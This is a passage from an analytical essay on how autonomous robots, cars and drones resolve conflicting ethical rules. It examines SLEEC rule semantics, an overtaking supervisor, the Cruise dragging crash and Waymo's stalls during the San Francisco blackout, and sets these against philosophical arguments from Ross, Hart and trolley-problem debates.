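Suppose a patient stops early, has already had encouragement and is not hurt. The first two exceptions both apply, so the robot follows the later one and asks the patient what to do. In general, the robot carries out obligation Oᵢ when conditions C₀, C₁, …, Cᵢ all hold and Cᵢ₊₁ does not. A later exception therefore counts only if every earlier one also holds. Calinescu and colleagues instead let the outermost exception decide. If that means the last one in the list that holds, the two readings can produce different behaviour from the same text:

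| Too few repetitions | Already encouraged | Physical problem | SLEEC@run.time | Last exception that holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Ask the patient | Ask the patient |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Alert a nurse | Alert a nurse |
| Yes | No | Yes | Encourage the patient | Alert a nurse |
| No | No | Yes | Show the next exercise | Alert a nurse |

De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order so that the robot would not treat a lack of motivation as an injury. They want the robot's main software to handle severe problems. But a patient who finishes every repetition and then reports a painful knee still gets another exercise.

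Their mealtime rule has a more serious gap. If the patient is not ready to eat, the robot reminds them. If the patient is asleep, it wakes them gently, but if they are in REM sleep, it lets them sleep and informs a nurse. By the last exception, the robot alerts a nurse if the patient risks hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar). Under the team's reading, that alert can happen only when the patient is in REM sleep, so a patient who is awake and at risk gets a reminder to eat instead.

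The team ran 750 tests with random conditions, and the robot received the correct obligation every time. These tests could not expose the mealtime gap, because the expected answers came from the same reading of the rules. The team also interviewed four experts, who suggested several changes. All four were researchers in computing-related fields who had published on SLEEC rules, so no patient or nurse reviewed the list.

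### Robots and response times

For the 750 tests, the team used a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot with a Raspberry Pi computer, and fed it simulated sensor conditions. The enforcement software ran on a separate workstation and communicated with the robot over Wi-Fi. On average, the obligation arrived 76.1 milliseconds after conditions changed, and the longest delay was 104 milliseconds. The enforcer accounted for 43.6 milliseconds of the average delay, and evaluating the rules took only 1.68 milliseconds. A car travelling at 10 metres per second would cover about 76 centimetres during the average delay. The delay does not include the time a real robot needs to recognise that a patient is in pain.

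In 5,500 further tests with artificial rules, doubling the number of clauses roughly quadrupled the evaluation time. This is not an obstacle at present, because the largest published example the team considered has 39 rules for a car, and a set of that size took about 15 milliseconds to evaluate.

The team also installed the system on ARI, a humanoid robot, and showed it following the training rule. This version ignores time limits, so it can't yet apply the one-minute rest or the mealtime rule's five-minute deadline.

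All these rules use yes-or-no conditions. In the team's program, a room is too warm at 26°C but acceptable at 25.9°C. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) proposes fuzzy logic instead, in which a statement can be partly true. That would make the robot's behaviour change more gradually near the limit, but people would have to decide which temperature counts as half too warm.

### A supervisor for everyday driving

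Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) at Delft University of Technology propose a different check for cars in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*. They add a supervisor that monitors how well the car's behaviour serves the people it affects. In their scenario, a car catches up with a slow cyclist on a narrow two-way road. The car can stay behind, which delays its occupant and may unnerve the cyclist, or cross into the oncoming lane to overtake.

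The supervisor gives each of three parties a score between 0 and 1. The policymaker's score falls when the car leaves its lane. The cyclist's score falls when the car comes within 8 metres, and falls further if the car stays that close for more than 5 seconds in total. The driver's score falls after the car spends 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist. If any score drops below 0.7, the supervisor triggers a new plan, and the planner may then temporarily reduce the penalty for breaking traffic rules.

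Suryana and colleagues simulated the scenario with and without the supervisor. Without it, the car kept stopping and starting behind the cyclist and reached its goal in 35 seconds. With it, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds, and the car overtook and arrived after 18 seconds. The scores dipped during the manoeuvre and then recovered.

The car saved 17 seconds by breaking a rule, and the designers' settings largely determined that it would. After 10 seconds of close following, the driver's score is e^(−0.2(t − 10)), which falls below the 0.7 threshold at about 11.8 seconds. With the same constant, the car can go about 1.8 metres over the centre line before the policymaker's score falls to 0.7. If the cyclist's score also falls at that rate inside 8 metres, any pass closer than about 6 metres takes it below the threshold. A narrow road does not have that much room, so the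 supervisor would then flag the manoeuvre it had prompted.

All three parties have the same threshold, so a driver's impatience can trigger a new plan just as a cyclist's danger can. The trigger signals that someone's interests are suffering, and the planner's weights then determine what happens. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that the trigger does not resolve conflicts between values, and that the thresholds do not capture how a driver judges whether oncoming traffic or a hill makes overtaking unsafe.

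*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) also gives interested parties a say in the behaviour of a taxi that learns by trial and error. One software component represents the taxi company and another law enforcement. When the taxi stops on the road beside an almost empty car park, the program builds arguments from facts about the scene, such as whether the taxi is in service and how heavy the traffic is. Designers still write the norms and the rules that connect those norms to the facts.

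### Language models with a fixed ranking

*Springdrift* (2026), a system for running language-model agents, settles conflicts between norms at run time with a fixed procedure rather than a language model's judgment, even though a model can interpret situations that nobody described in advance. The system classifies each norm as required, advisable or indifferent and assigns it to a level. Ethical norms have a priority of 6000, legal norms 5000, prudential norms 4500, physical safety 3500 and etiquette 1000. The norm with the higher priority takes precedence, and the same norms always give the same result.

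Springdrift is a software agent that controls no vehicle, and its ranking of norms would have to be applied carefully to one. Suppose a car must cross a solid line to avoid a child. If the program classifies the danger to the child under physical safety, the car stays in its lane because the legal norm ranks higher, but if it classifies the danger under ethics, the car swerves. Anyone testing such a system on a car or robot would therefore have to check how it classifies norms, for instance by describing the same scene in different words and seeing whether the decision changes.

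### Negotiating while the drone is in the air

In February 2026, Autili and colleagues argued that the people affected by a system should be able to negotiate ethical trade-offs while it is running. They adopt the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard and soft ethics. Hard ethics is what law, regulation and safety require, which negotiation cannot change. Soft ethics covers the remaining choices. In their example of a monitoring drone, aviation safety and airspace rules are fixed, but people can negotiate the balance between good data, privacy and undisturbed wildlife. The right balance may differ between a residential area and a reserve, or between seasons.

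Designers would specify how the drone learns people's preferences, detects conflicts, stays within the law and records the reasons for its decisions, instead of specifying that balance themselves. Autili and colleagues list research questions but propose no concrete solution, so their negotiating drone is only an illustration. SLEEC@run.time, by contrast, runs on physical robots, and the Delft supervisor works in simulation.

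The argument for negotiation is most persuasive when several choices are lawful and the vehicle can afford to wait. A village event that begins after take-off changes what residents can reasonably ask, and no earlier plan could have consulted them about it. But a negotiation needs a procedure, and the procedure can decide the outcome. Suppose the drone can survey the reserve now, survey the village now or wait until evening, and three parties rank these options as follows:

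| Party | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone operator | Reserve | Village | Evening |
| Conservation agency | Village | Evening | Reserve |
| Residents | Evening | Reserve | Village |

Two of the three prefer the reserve to the village, two prefer the village to the evening, and two prefer the evening to the reserve. If they vote first between the reserve and the village, and then between the winner and the evening, the evening wins. If they start with the village and the evening, the reserve wins. If they start with the evening and the reserve, the village wins. An engineer who fixed the order of the votes months earlier therefore decided the outcome without knowing it.

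A single score for each option would avoid this circle, but someone would have to decide how many disturbed nests equal an hour of filming people's gardens. Most existing methods of automated negotiation deal with prices, which give the parties a common measure. Autili and colleagues want to avoid reducing privacy, fairness and sustainability to one number, but they don't say how the parties would then reach agreement.

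Some of those affected cannot take part in the negotiation. Birds need someone to speak for them, and a walker crossing the reserve may not know that a negotiation is under way. Designers have to decide who represents them and how much weight to give each representative. Consulting residents also means collecting information about them, which may intrude on the privacy the negotiation is meant to protect. Residents who exaggerate their objections may get a better result than honest ones.

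Time also limits negotiation. If the drone has 20 minutes of battery left, a five-minute consultation uses a quarter of it. Planners must also specify before take-off what the drone should do while it waits. A car approaching a pedestrian has no time to consult anyone. Software could negotiate on people's behalf in milliseconds, but only with preferences it had collected earlier, which may not fit the new situation.

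### What an inspector could certify

An inspector can approve limits for a negotiating drone, because a model checker can test whether it stays in permitted airspace whatever the parties agree. But which lawful flight the drone will choose depends on a negotiation that has not yet happened, so the inspector cannot predict it. Ethan's proof covers any set of labelled plans because the ranking stays the same, whereas a negotiation has no fixed ranking. With SLEEC@run.time, staff can upload a new rule during operation. The earlier checks do not cover the changed set of rules, so someone has to repeat them before the upload.

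In *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025) propose that developers do more of the work of resolving conflicts in advance. Developers would model an encounter, such as a car passing a cyclist, and search the model for situations in which the car's goals clash with someone's values. They would then show these situations to the people concerned and revise the model. Cyclists might say, for example, that they mind spray and noise as well as how close the car passes. Developers would then give the car a ranking of its goals for each context and specify when it must hand over control.

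Rakow and colleagues accept that developers will miss some conflicts, so they would also record what happens on the road and let people report behaviour they object to. The reports would help developers revise the design, and an inspector could examine each revision before cars used it. A cyclist frightened by a car would get no immediate remedy, but other cyclists might benefit from the next version.

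## Two road incidents in which a fixed response failed

Two incidents in San Francisco led robotaxi companies to change responses they had fixed in advance. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of the city, and some driverless Waymo taxis waited at junctions until remote staff confirmed that they could cross.

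There is no public evidence that either company's cars had an ethics module, meaning software like Ethan that compares actions under moral principles. The cases matter because each fixed response had a ranking of priorities built in. After some collisions, Cruise's response prioritized getting out of traffic over staying still until someone had checked on the person the car might have hit. Waymo's prioritized extra certainty about a crossing over keeping the junction clear.

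### How the Cruise car came to drag a pedestrian

Cruise (2024) published a law firm's investigation of the accident, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines from the two documents. The accident happened at about 9:29 pm on 2 October. The empty robotaxi was driving beside a Nissan with a human driver. Times in this table are counted from the moment the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

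| Time (seconds) | Event | Robotaxi's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk against the signal | 5.5 |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph in the next lane | 17.6 |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer away | 19.1 |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
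| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over | Rising to 7.7 |
| 5.8 | Uneven wheel rotation triggers another stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, about 20 feet (6 metres) further on | 0 |

The robotaxi stood still for about a twentieth of a second. Its software had registered a collision but got the pedestrian's position wrong. She was so close to the front of the car that the lidar, which measures distance with laser light, could no longer detect most of her. It could still detect one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

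If the software had classified the impact as frontal instead, the car would have made an emergency stop. For a side impact, Cruise's engineers had prescribed a stop in the outermost lane, away from moving traffic. The car was already in that lane, but its map showed the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software rejected the spot and drove on to find another. With a correct map, the car might have stayed still despite the mistake about the impact.

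The car had also stopped reliably recognising the pedestrian as a person. Exponent found that this did not affect what the car did next, because after a collision the software treated anything other than a motor vehicle as a pedestrian. The engineers had therefore decided that the car should pull over after some collisions even if it might have hit someone. Better sensing would have prevented the dragging in this case, but the decision to pull over after such collisions was a choice about priorities.

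### Why pulling over was the prescribed response

A stationary car in a traffic lane at night blocks other road users and may cause a second crash. Cruise designed the pull-over to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", its version of the fallback that road rules elsewhere require. Koopman points out that, despite its name, the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the lowest level available. He also suggests that public criticism may have influenced the design, since stranded robotaxis had blocked San Francisco's streets several times, including a long line of Cruise cars that August.

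Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should have waited for them, and that no car should move after a collision until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath.

A rough calculation supports him. Suppose dragging a trapped person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute, and remote staff need a minute to check. The car should pull over at once only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 1 in 10,000. That much confidence was hardly justified when the software had lost track of a pedestrian less than two seconds earlier. The figure of 10,000 is debatable, but even at 100 the car should have waited unless it was 99% sure that nobody was there.

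Another fixed response limited the harm. As the pedestrian's body resisted the car's movement, one rear wheel turned at a different speed from the others, and the software treated this as a fault and stopped the car. Otherwise the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet (30 metres). The fault rule worked without detecting the pedestrian because stopping happened to be the right response both to a wheel fault and to dragging a person.

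In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles, as Koopman records. The recall updated the collision-detection software so that a car would stay still after a crash like this one, putting the possibility of a trapped person ahead of clearing the lane.

### Waymo's cars in the power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services, that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The cars are designed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases a car also sends remote staff a request to confirm that it can go, and waits until they reply.

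According to Waymo, this caused no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars remained at the junctions. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Three days after the power cut, Waymo reported in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the cut.

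The filing also records 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, possibly as many as 64 cars. City officials put the number at more than 60 (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

Waymo cautions that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion or another driver's behaviour. This is fair, but its filing doesn't separate those stops from the rest. It also omits the number of requests, how long staff took to answer them and how many cars were waiting.

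*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's transport and emergency services, lists 42 incidents with autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire, and one public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The agency thinks its figures are too low because staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

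Emergency dispatchers who wanted cars moved also had to wait. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. At 5:46 p.m., the mayor resorted to texting Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire crew, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

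The backlog of requests cannot explain every blockage. Firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. and had to move a Waymo car out of the way of other crews, more than two and a half hours before the requests surged. Most of the city's reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Refusing new passengers did not move cars already stuck in junctions.

### Why asking for help stopped working

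Remote staff can answer only so many questions a minute. With N cars, staff who can give C answers a minute, and cars that drive for Z minutes between one answer and the next request, the average time R from request to answer in an overloaded system settles at

R = N/C − Z.

Suppose 20 people each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. Suppose also that each car in a blackout drives for ten minutes between requests. These numbers are invented because Waymo has not published its own.

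| Outage | Cars affected | Requests if nobody has to wait | Typical wait | Cars waiting at any time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80 | 8 a minute | About 30 seconds | About 4 |
| Large | 800 | 80 a minute | 10 minutes | 400 |

In the large outage, half the fleet is stopped at any moment, although every car follows the same rule and all staff work at the same speed. Waymo could avoid the queue by doubling its staff or by having its cars send requests half as often. A real blackout would be worse, because a stopped car also holds up the cars behind it. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. An approach that treats each car as independent would struggle with this, since a car with permission to cross still can't do so until the one in front has moved.

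Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when it had few cars on the road, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and that the company had suffered an "operational management failure".

The harm the rule could do had increased with the size of the fleet. If one car waits two minutes at a dark junction, a few drivers lose a little time, and the extra check may prevent a crash. If hundreds of cars wait, they may hold up an ambulance. The people who first chose caution weighed it against a small delay, and nobody seems to have reconsidered as the potential delay grew.

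Waymo has since made two main changes. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which lets cars there cross junctions without asking for confirmation, because keeping junctions clear now takes priority in a large outage. But this relies on someone marking the region in time and on the message reaching the cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the December power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks.

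### The two remedies can conflict

More accurate sensing would have kept the Cruise car still but done little for Waymo, whose cars generally recognised the dark signals. More remote staff would have shortened Waymo's queue but could not have helped the Cruise car, which set off again after a twentieth of a second.

The sensible advice after the Cruise crash was to wait for a person, but after the blackout it was also sensible to ask people less often. Both can be right, because collisions are rare and dark signals are common in a blackout. In an earthquake, however, many cars might hit debris or people while the signals are also out. If a car that may have someone underneath it joins the same ten-minute queue as cars that need help at junctions, waiting for a person becomes dangerous too.

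Planners can prepare for this by putting collision reports at the front of the queue. A robotaxi, like a naval vehicle that must wait for its commander, also needs a planned response in case nobody replies within, say, 30 seconds. A car at a junction where the traffic lights are out could then proceed as at a four-way stop, while a car that has hit something would stay where it is and call the emergency services.

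### What regulators did in 2026

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether autonomous vehicles may use public roads, adopted new rules in April 2026. The rules require companies to respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Local emergency officials can also order companies to clear an area. The companies must then direct their fleets to leave within two minutes, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. The rules also set standards for remote staff and require reports of immobilised vehicles.

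The 30-second rule addresses the hours dispatchers spent on hold but doesn't limit how long a car may wait for an answer. The order to leave an area may also be hard to follow in a blackout, when cars that could otherwise drive away are stuck in traffic.

The CPUC has concentrated on passengers. In May 2026 its staff asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions, and in August they approved the company's expansion to more of the state. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stopped cars could block its trolleys, citing the December outage. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) ruled the objection outside the scope of the review because the DMV oversees whether the vehicles can operate safely on the road. The CPUC's proposed *Track 1A Decision* (2026), from September, covers permits, exemptions and airports and has no section on the outage.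 Neither document determines what caused the stops.

Later events suggest that a fix for blackouts does not cover other disruptions. After Waymo's cars contributed to gridlock on the Fourth of July, San Francisco's mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). In November the DMV ordered the company off California's freeways as an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo linked the order to its cars' encounters with construction zones. A day later, Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, described cars that could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

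### The case for the fixed responses

Human drivers also make mistakes, sometimes worse ones. The Nissan's driver hit the pedestrian without braking and fled. A human driver in the robotaxi's place probably could not have avoided her. She landed in the lane 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, and Exponent estimated that a driver needs 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react to an expected hazard and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to stop.

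Koopman is more critical of the first collision. The car more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. It also had just enough time to stop if it had braked as soon as she landed in front of it. There is little disagreement about the dragging. Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without investigating. A comparison with human drivers therefore helps Cruise's case on the first collision but not on the dragging.

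Waymo has a stronger claim to be safer than human drivers overall. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026), an article about a CNN investigation, reports that Waymo's data show its cars are much less likely to cause crashes with serious injuries. The investigation also found disruption to emergency crews. A fleet with a good overall record can still have a bad rule for blackouts, so the rule should be judged against how the same cars would perform under a better one.

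Fixed responses may also prevent harm that nobody records. If a damaged car leaves a busy lane and no one runs into it, there is no accident to report. The same is true when remote staff tell a car to wait and it avoids a driver who ignores a traffic light that has lost power. Incident reports are biased against fixed responses because they include the harm these responses do but omit most of the harm they prevent.

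The companies could also correct their rules across a whole fleet with a software update, whereas a driver who learns from a crash changes only their own driving. But the correction came only after someone was seriously injured in one case and an ambulance arrived 40 minutes late in the other.

Correction also requires companies to disclose what happened. Cruise's first two written reports to the federal road safety regulator omitted the dragging. The DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because, it said, Cruise had not disclosed the second movement. Cruise eventually ceased operations. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo at first refused to give the CPUC its number of stops, citing trade secrets. Waymo released the total three weeks later.

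### Data that would test this defence

To judge the pull-over rule, regulators would need a record of every collision, including minor ones, showing where the software placed the impact, where it actually occurred, whether the car moved afterwards, and whether anyone suffered further harm. They could then compare injuries from cars that moved with injuries that occurred when another vehicle hit a car that had stayed in place. Real accidents would supply this evidence slowly. Cruise had reported no earlier injury to a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving. Engineers would therefore also have to run staged tests, with dummies in front of, beside and under the car.

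The most useful number for judging the confirmation rule is how often staff told a car not to cross. If they refused 1 request in 10,000, the check could have prevented very few crashes, and Waymo could drop it in most conditions. If they refused 1 in 50, letting cars cross without asking might be dangerous. The 7,000 crossings can't settle whether cars can safely cross without asking, because even if none led to a crash, the true crash rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,300, at 95% confidence. Some of those crossings also had a person's approval, so they are even weaker evidence about cars that decide alone.

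The city wants the number, length and location of the stops. If analysts also had the time of each request and reply, they could replay the evening in simulation under the old and new rules and compare the delays to emergency vehicles. They should then repeat the simulation with more cars, fewer staff and a failed phone network. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman similarly argued that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake.

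## Whether rules made in advance can settle moral conflicts

Cruise and Waymo each replaced a bad fixed response with a better one. Some philosophers doubt that better rules would ever be enough, because they think people can't settle every moral conflict before it arises. Most of them wrote about human conduct, law or moral theory, so their arguments may matter less for a vehicle with one narrow task than for a robot that has to handle any situation.

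### Choosing for many crashes at once

In the trolley problem, a bystander acting alone has a moment to decide whether to divert the train. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) that this is a poor model for driverless cars, because engineers, companies, lawyers and officials decide together, long before any accident, how a car should respond. Their program then applies to every crash the fleet has.

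Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, lists three more differences between trolley cases and programming a car. In a trolley case, only a handful of facts matter, blame is set aside, and the outcome of each choice is certain. People who program a car have to consider all the facts of a real road, legal and moral responsibility, and risk, since they do not know which accidents the car will face.

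None of this counts against deciding beforehand. Nyholm thinks it is unavoidable, because human drivers often react too slowly to take over in an emergency. Nyholm compares leaving out a program for accidents to thinking that the Titanic needed no lifeboats because it was unsinkable.

*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) defends the use of trolley cases. In one case, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A driverless car could brake, letting the motorcyclist hit and kill the pedestrians, or it could save them by accelerating into the motorcyclist, who would die. Keeling thinks it is permissible for the car to brake. If so, avoiding harm cannot be the only thing that matters, and a planner should not aim only to minimise total harm. We can learn this from the case even if it never happens, just as physicists learn about real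 gases from a law about ideal ones.

Keeling gives a similar answer about risk. Decision theorists usually list the possible states of the world, ω₁ to ωₙ, and choose the action a with the highest value of

Σ cr(ωᵢ) · u(a(ωᵢ)).

Here cr(ωᵢ) is the car's degree of belief that ωᵢ is the actual state, a(ωᵢ) is the outcome of the action in that state, and u is the moral value of that outcome. Trolley cases help people choose u, and the car estimates cr on the road. For example, a pedestrian at a crossing may or may not step out, and designers might choose these values for u:

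| Action | Pedestrian steps out | Pedestrian waits |
|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | −1,000 | 0 |
| Slow down | −50 | −10 |

If the car estimates a 10% chance that the pedestrian will step out, the score is −100 for keeping its speed and −14 for slowing, so it slows. At 0.1%, the scores are −1 and about −10, so it keeps its speed. The scores are equal at about 1%, so by choosing four numbers, the designers have decided that the car should slow for any higher risk, although they do not know when or where it will meet one.

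Several parties have to agree on such numbers, so the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich treats the matter as a social choice that calls for compromise. Keeling agrees that the public must broadly accept the result but argues that public acceptance is not enough, since a society could agree on immoral principles.

### What a driving program can work out

Himmelreich and others also doubt that a car could use the answers that trolley cases provide. Keeling calls this the Impossible Deliberation Argument:

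1. Answers based on trolley cases are explicit rules for the car to follow.
2. Driving software usually relies on neural networks, which contain no explicit rules.
3. A car therefore cannot deliberate in the way these answers require.

Keeling accepts the argument against one use of trolley cases, in a "collision optimisation algorithm", which takes a description of a dilemma and returns the permitted actions. The philosopher Derek Leben proposed one that compares everyone's chances of survival and picks the action that gives the worst-off person the best chance. Suppose braking gives a car's passenger a 95% chance and a cyclist 30%, while swerving gives them 60% and 50%. Leben's rule selects swerving, because its lowest chance is 50%, compared with 30% for braking. But if swerving would also leave an unseen pedestrian with a 20% chance, the correct choice under the rule is braking. A real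 car often lacks data on how many people are involved, let alone their chances.

Keeling replies that a moral theory can be useful even if the car's software doesn't apply it. A criterion of rightness explains what makes an action right, while a decision procedure is a method for choosing an action. A utilitarian believes that the right action is the one that does the most good, but may still advise people to be grateful and kind instead of calculating consequences, if that does more good. Keeling wants philosophers to work out the criterion. Engineers, philosophers and other interested parties can then use it when they make technical decisions about the car.

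This answers the argument but gives the engineers a hard job. A learned system has no explicit rule against, say, killing one person as a means of saving others, so the engineers have to instil that principle through training. The Impossible Deliberation Argument never applied to mission orders or rulebooks, because the software that uses them follows explicit rules.

Rebecca Davnall thinks most of this effort is unnecessary. In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, Davnall argues from vehicle dynamics that a car facing one of these supposed dilemmas does best to make an emergency stop, so one fixed response would cover them all. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, notes that the claim is about cars in working order, so it would not help an aircraft whose brakes have failed on the runway. Davnall's argument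 also leaves open how fast a car should approach a crossing, which often determines whether it will need an emergency stop.

### Duties with no fixed order

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the British philosopher W. D. Ross gave the classic argument against ranking moral duties. He listed several basic duties, which he called "prima facie" duties, including keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, helping others and not harming them. Each counts in favour of an action, but a stronger duty can override it.

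Ross thinks you should break a promise to meet a friend for some trivial purpose if doing so would prevent a serious accident. But he thinks you should keep a promise if keeping it would do 1,000 units of good for one person and breaking it would do 1,001 for someone else. A strict ranking of promises and helping others cannot produce both answers. If promises rank higher, you have to let the accident happen, and if helping ranks higher, one extra unit of good is enough to justify breaking any promise.

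Assigning weights to duties works better. If a promise counted for 200 units, it would outweigh one extra unit of good but not the accident. But a promise to return a library book matters less than a promise to a dying parent, so the weight would have to change from case to case. Ross concluded that people must study each situation until they form a considered opinion about which duty is more pressing. But he accepted some general patterns, for instance that the duty not to harm people is usually stronger than the duty to help them.

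In a passage quoted in *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing*, John Stuart Mill held that if morality has several principles, "there should be a determinate order of precedence among them". Theorists usually supply that order with a ranking, a set of weights or an explicit decision procedure. Without one, two officers who accept all of Ross's duties can study the same situation and reach opposite conclusions, and neither has a rule that shows the other is wrong.

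Ross denied that duties have a general order, but he thought that one could be stronger in a particular case, so his view is less of a threat to a mission plan than it may seem. *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* gives a similar example, in which keeping a trivial promise conflicts with saving a life. There is stronger reason to save the life, so morality requires only that. A planner preparing one patrol needs to know whether this preserve, in this season, matters more than this pursuit, not whether protecting nature outranks military duty in general. Someone who knows enough of the facts can form Ross's considered opinion before the submarine leaves. The objection applies more strongly to Ethan's ranking, because one order of principles has to suit every emergency in a phase of flight.

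### Cases the lawmaker never imagined

A planner may not know enough of the facts, but the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why the problem goes beyond missing information. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he imagines a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule-makers have cars, buses and motorcycles in mind, and have not considered the child who arrives with an electric toy car.

Hart thought that lawmakers have two handicaps, which he called "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". In his example, the lawmakers who banned vehicles from the park did not foresee the toy car. They also never decided how much peace and quiet to give up for children's play, because they had no reason to think about it. Even a complete description of the toy would not reveal what they wanted. Someone has to choose, and that choice makes the rule's purpose more definite.

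The ban on vessels in the marine preserve could raise the same problem. Suppose the people who wrote it had fishing boats and ferries in mind, and a battery-powered submarine could cross the preserve almost silently. A biologist could measure how much the submarine disturbs the animals. But if the people who wrote the ban never considered how much disturbance they would accept for national defence, no measurement will settle the question.

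Hart wrote that people could make rules for every possibility if the world had a finite number of features and they knew all the ways these could combine. Brutzman and colleagues have built something close to such a world at the top level of their software, where planners can fill in every entry of the branch table. But a single report to that level can cover very different situations at sea. A fishing boat, a swimmer and a drifting mine may all be reported as "constraint", and the vehicle will take the same next step for each. The planners have then settled cases they never imagined. Hart warned against this when he criticised lawyers who gain certainty by fixing a rule's meaning in advance for cases they know nothing about.

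Hart thought that people need rules they can apply to plain cases without asking an official, but that they also need to leave some questions open until a real case arises. Legislators can leave a question open by setting a flexible standard, such as "due care", or by letting an official decide later. The collision regulations at sea combine fixed roles with permission to depart from them in immediate danger. Mission planners can fix the responses to plain cases and refer doubtful ones to a commander.

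Asking a person about doubtful cases works only if the vehicle can recognise them. If it classifies a dinghy full of refugees as ordinary surface traffic, it will stay 1,000 metres away without asking anyone.

### Judgement that nobody can write down

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser used a more sweeping argument against autonomous weapons in 2015. John Danaher sets it out in *Should we stop killer robots* (2015):

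1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if people can codify that judgement, meaning reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
2. Nobody can codify moral judgement.
3. An autonomous weapon therefore cannot exercise moral judgement.

Purves and his colleagues add that the laws and ethics of war require fighters who can exercise such judgement. They base the second step on the work of philosophers such as John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that applying any set of rules mechanically will sometimes seem wrong, however careful the rules are. They also cite Jonathan Dancy, who thinks that good moral judgement responds to the details of each case and does not depend on general principles.

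One reply, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, is that a good judge works out whether an action is wrong from its ordinary features. Unless this ability has no explanation, the judge must know, at least implicitly, regularities that connect those features with right and wrong, and moral principles specify such regularities. But it does not follow that anyone can write them all down, just as most people can recognise a friend's face but could not write instructions that would let a stranger do it.

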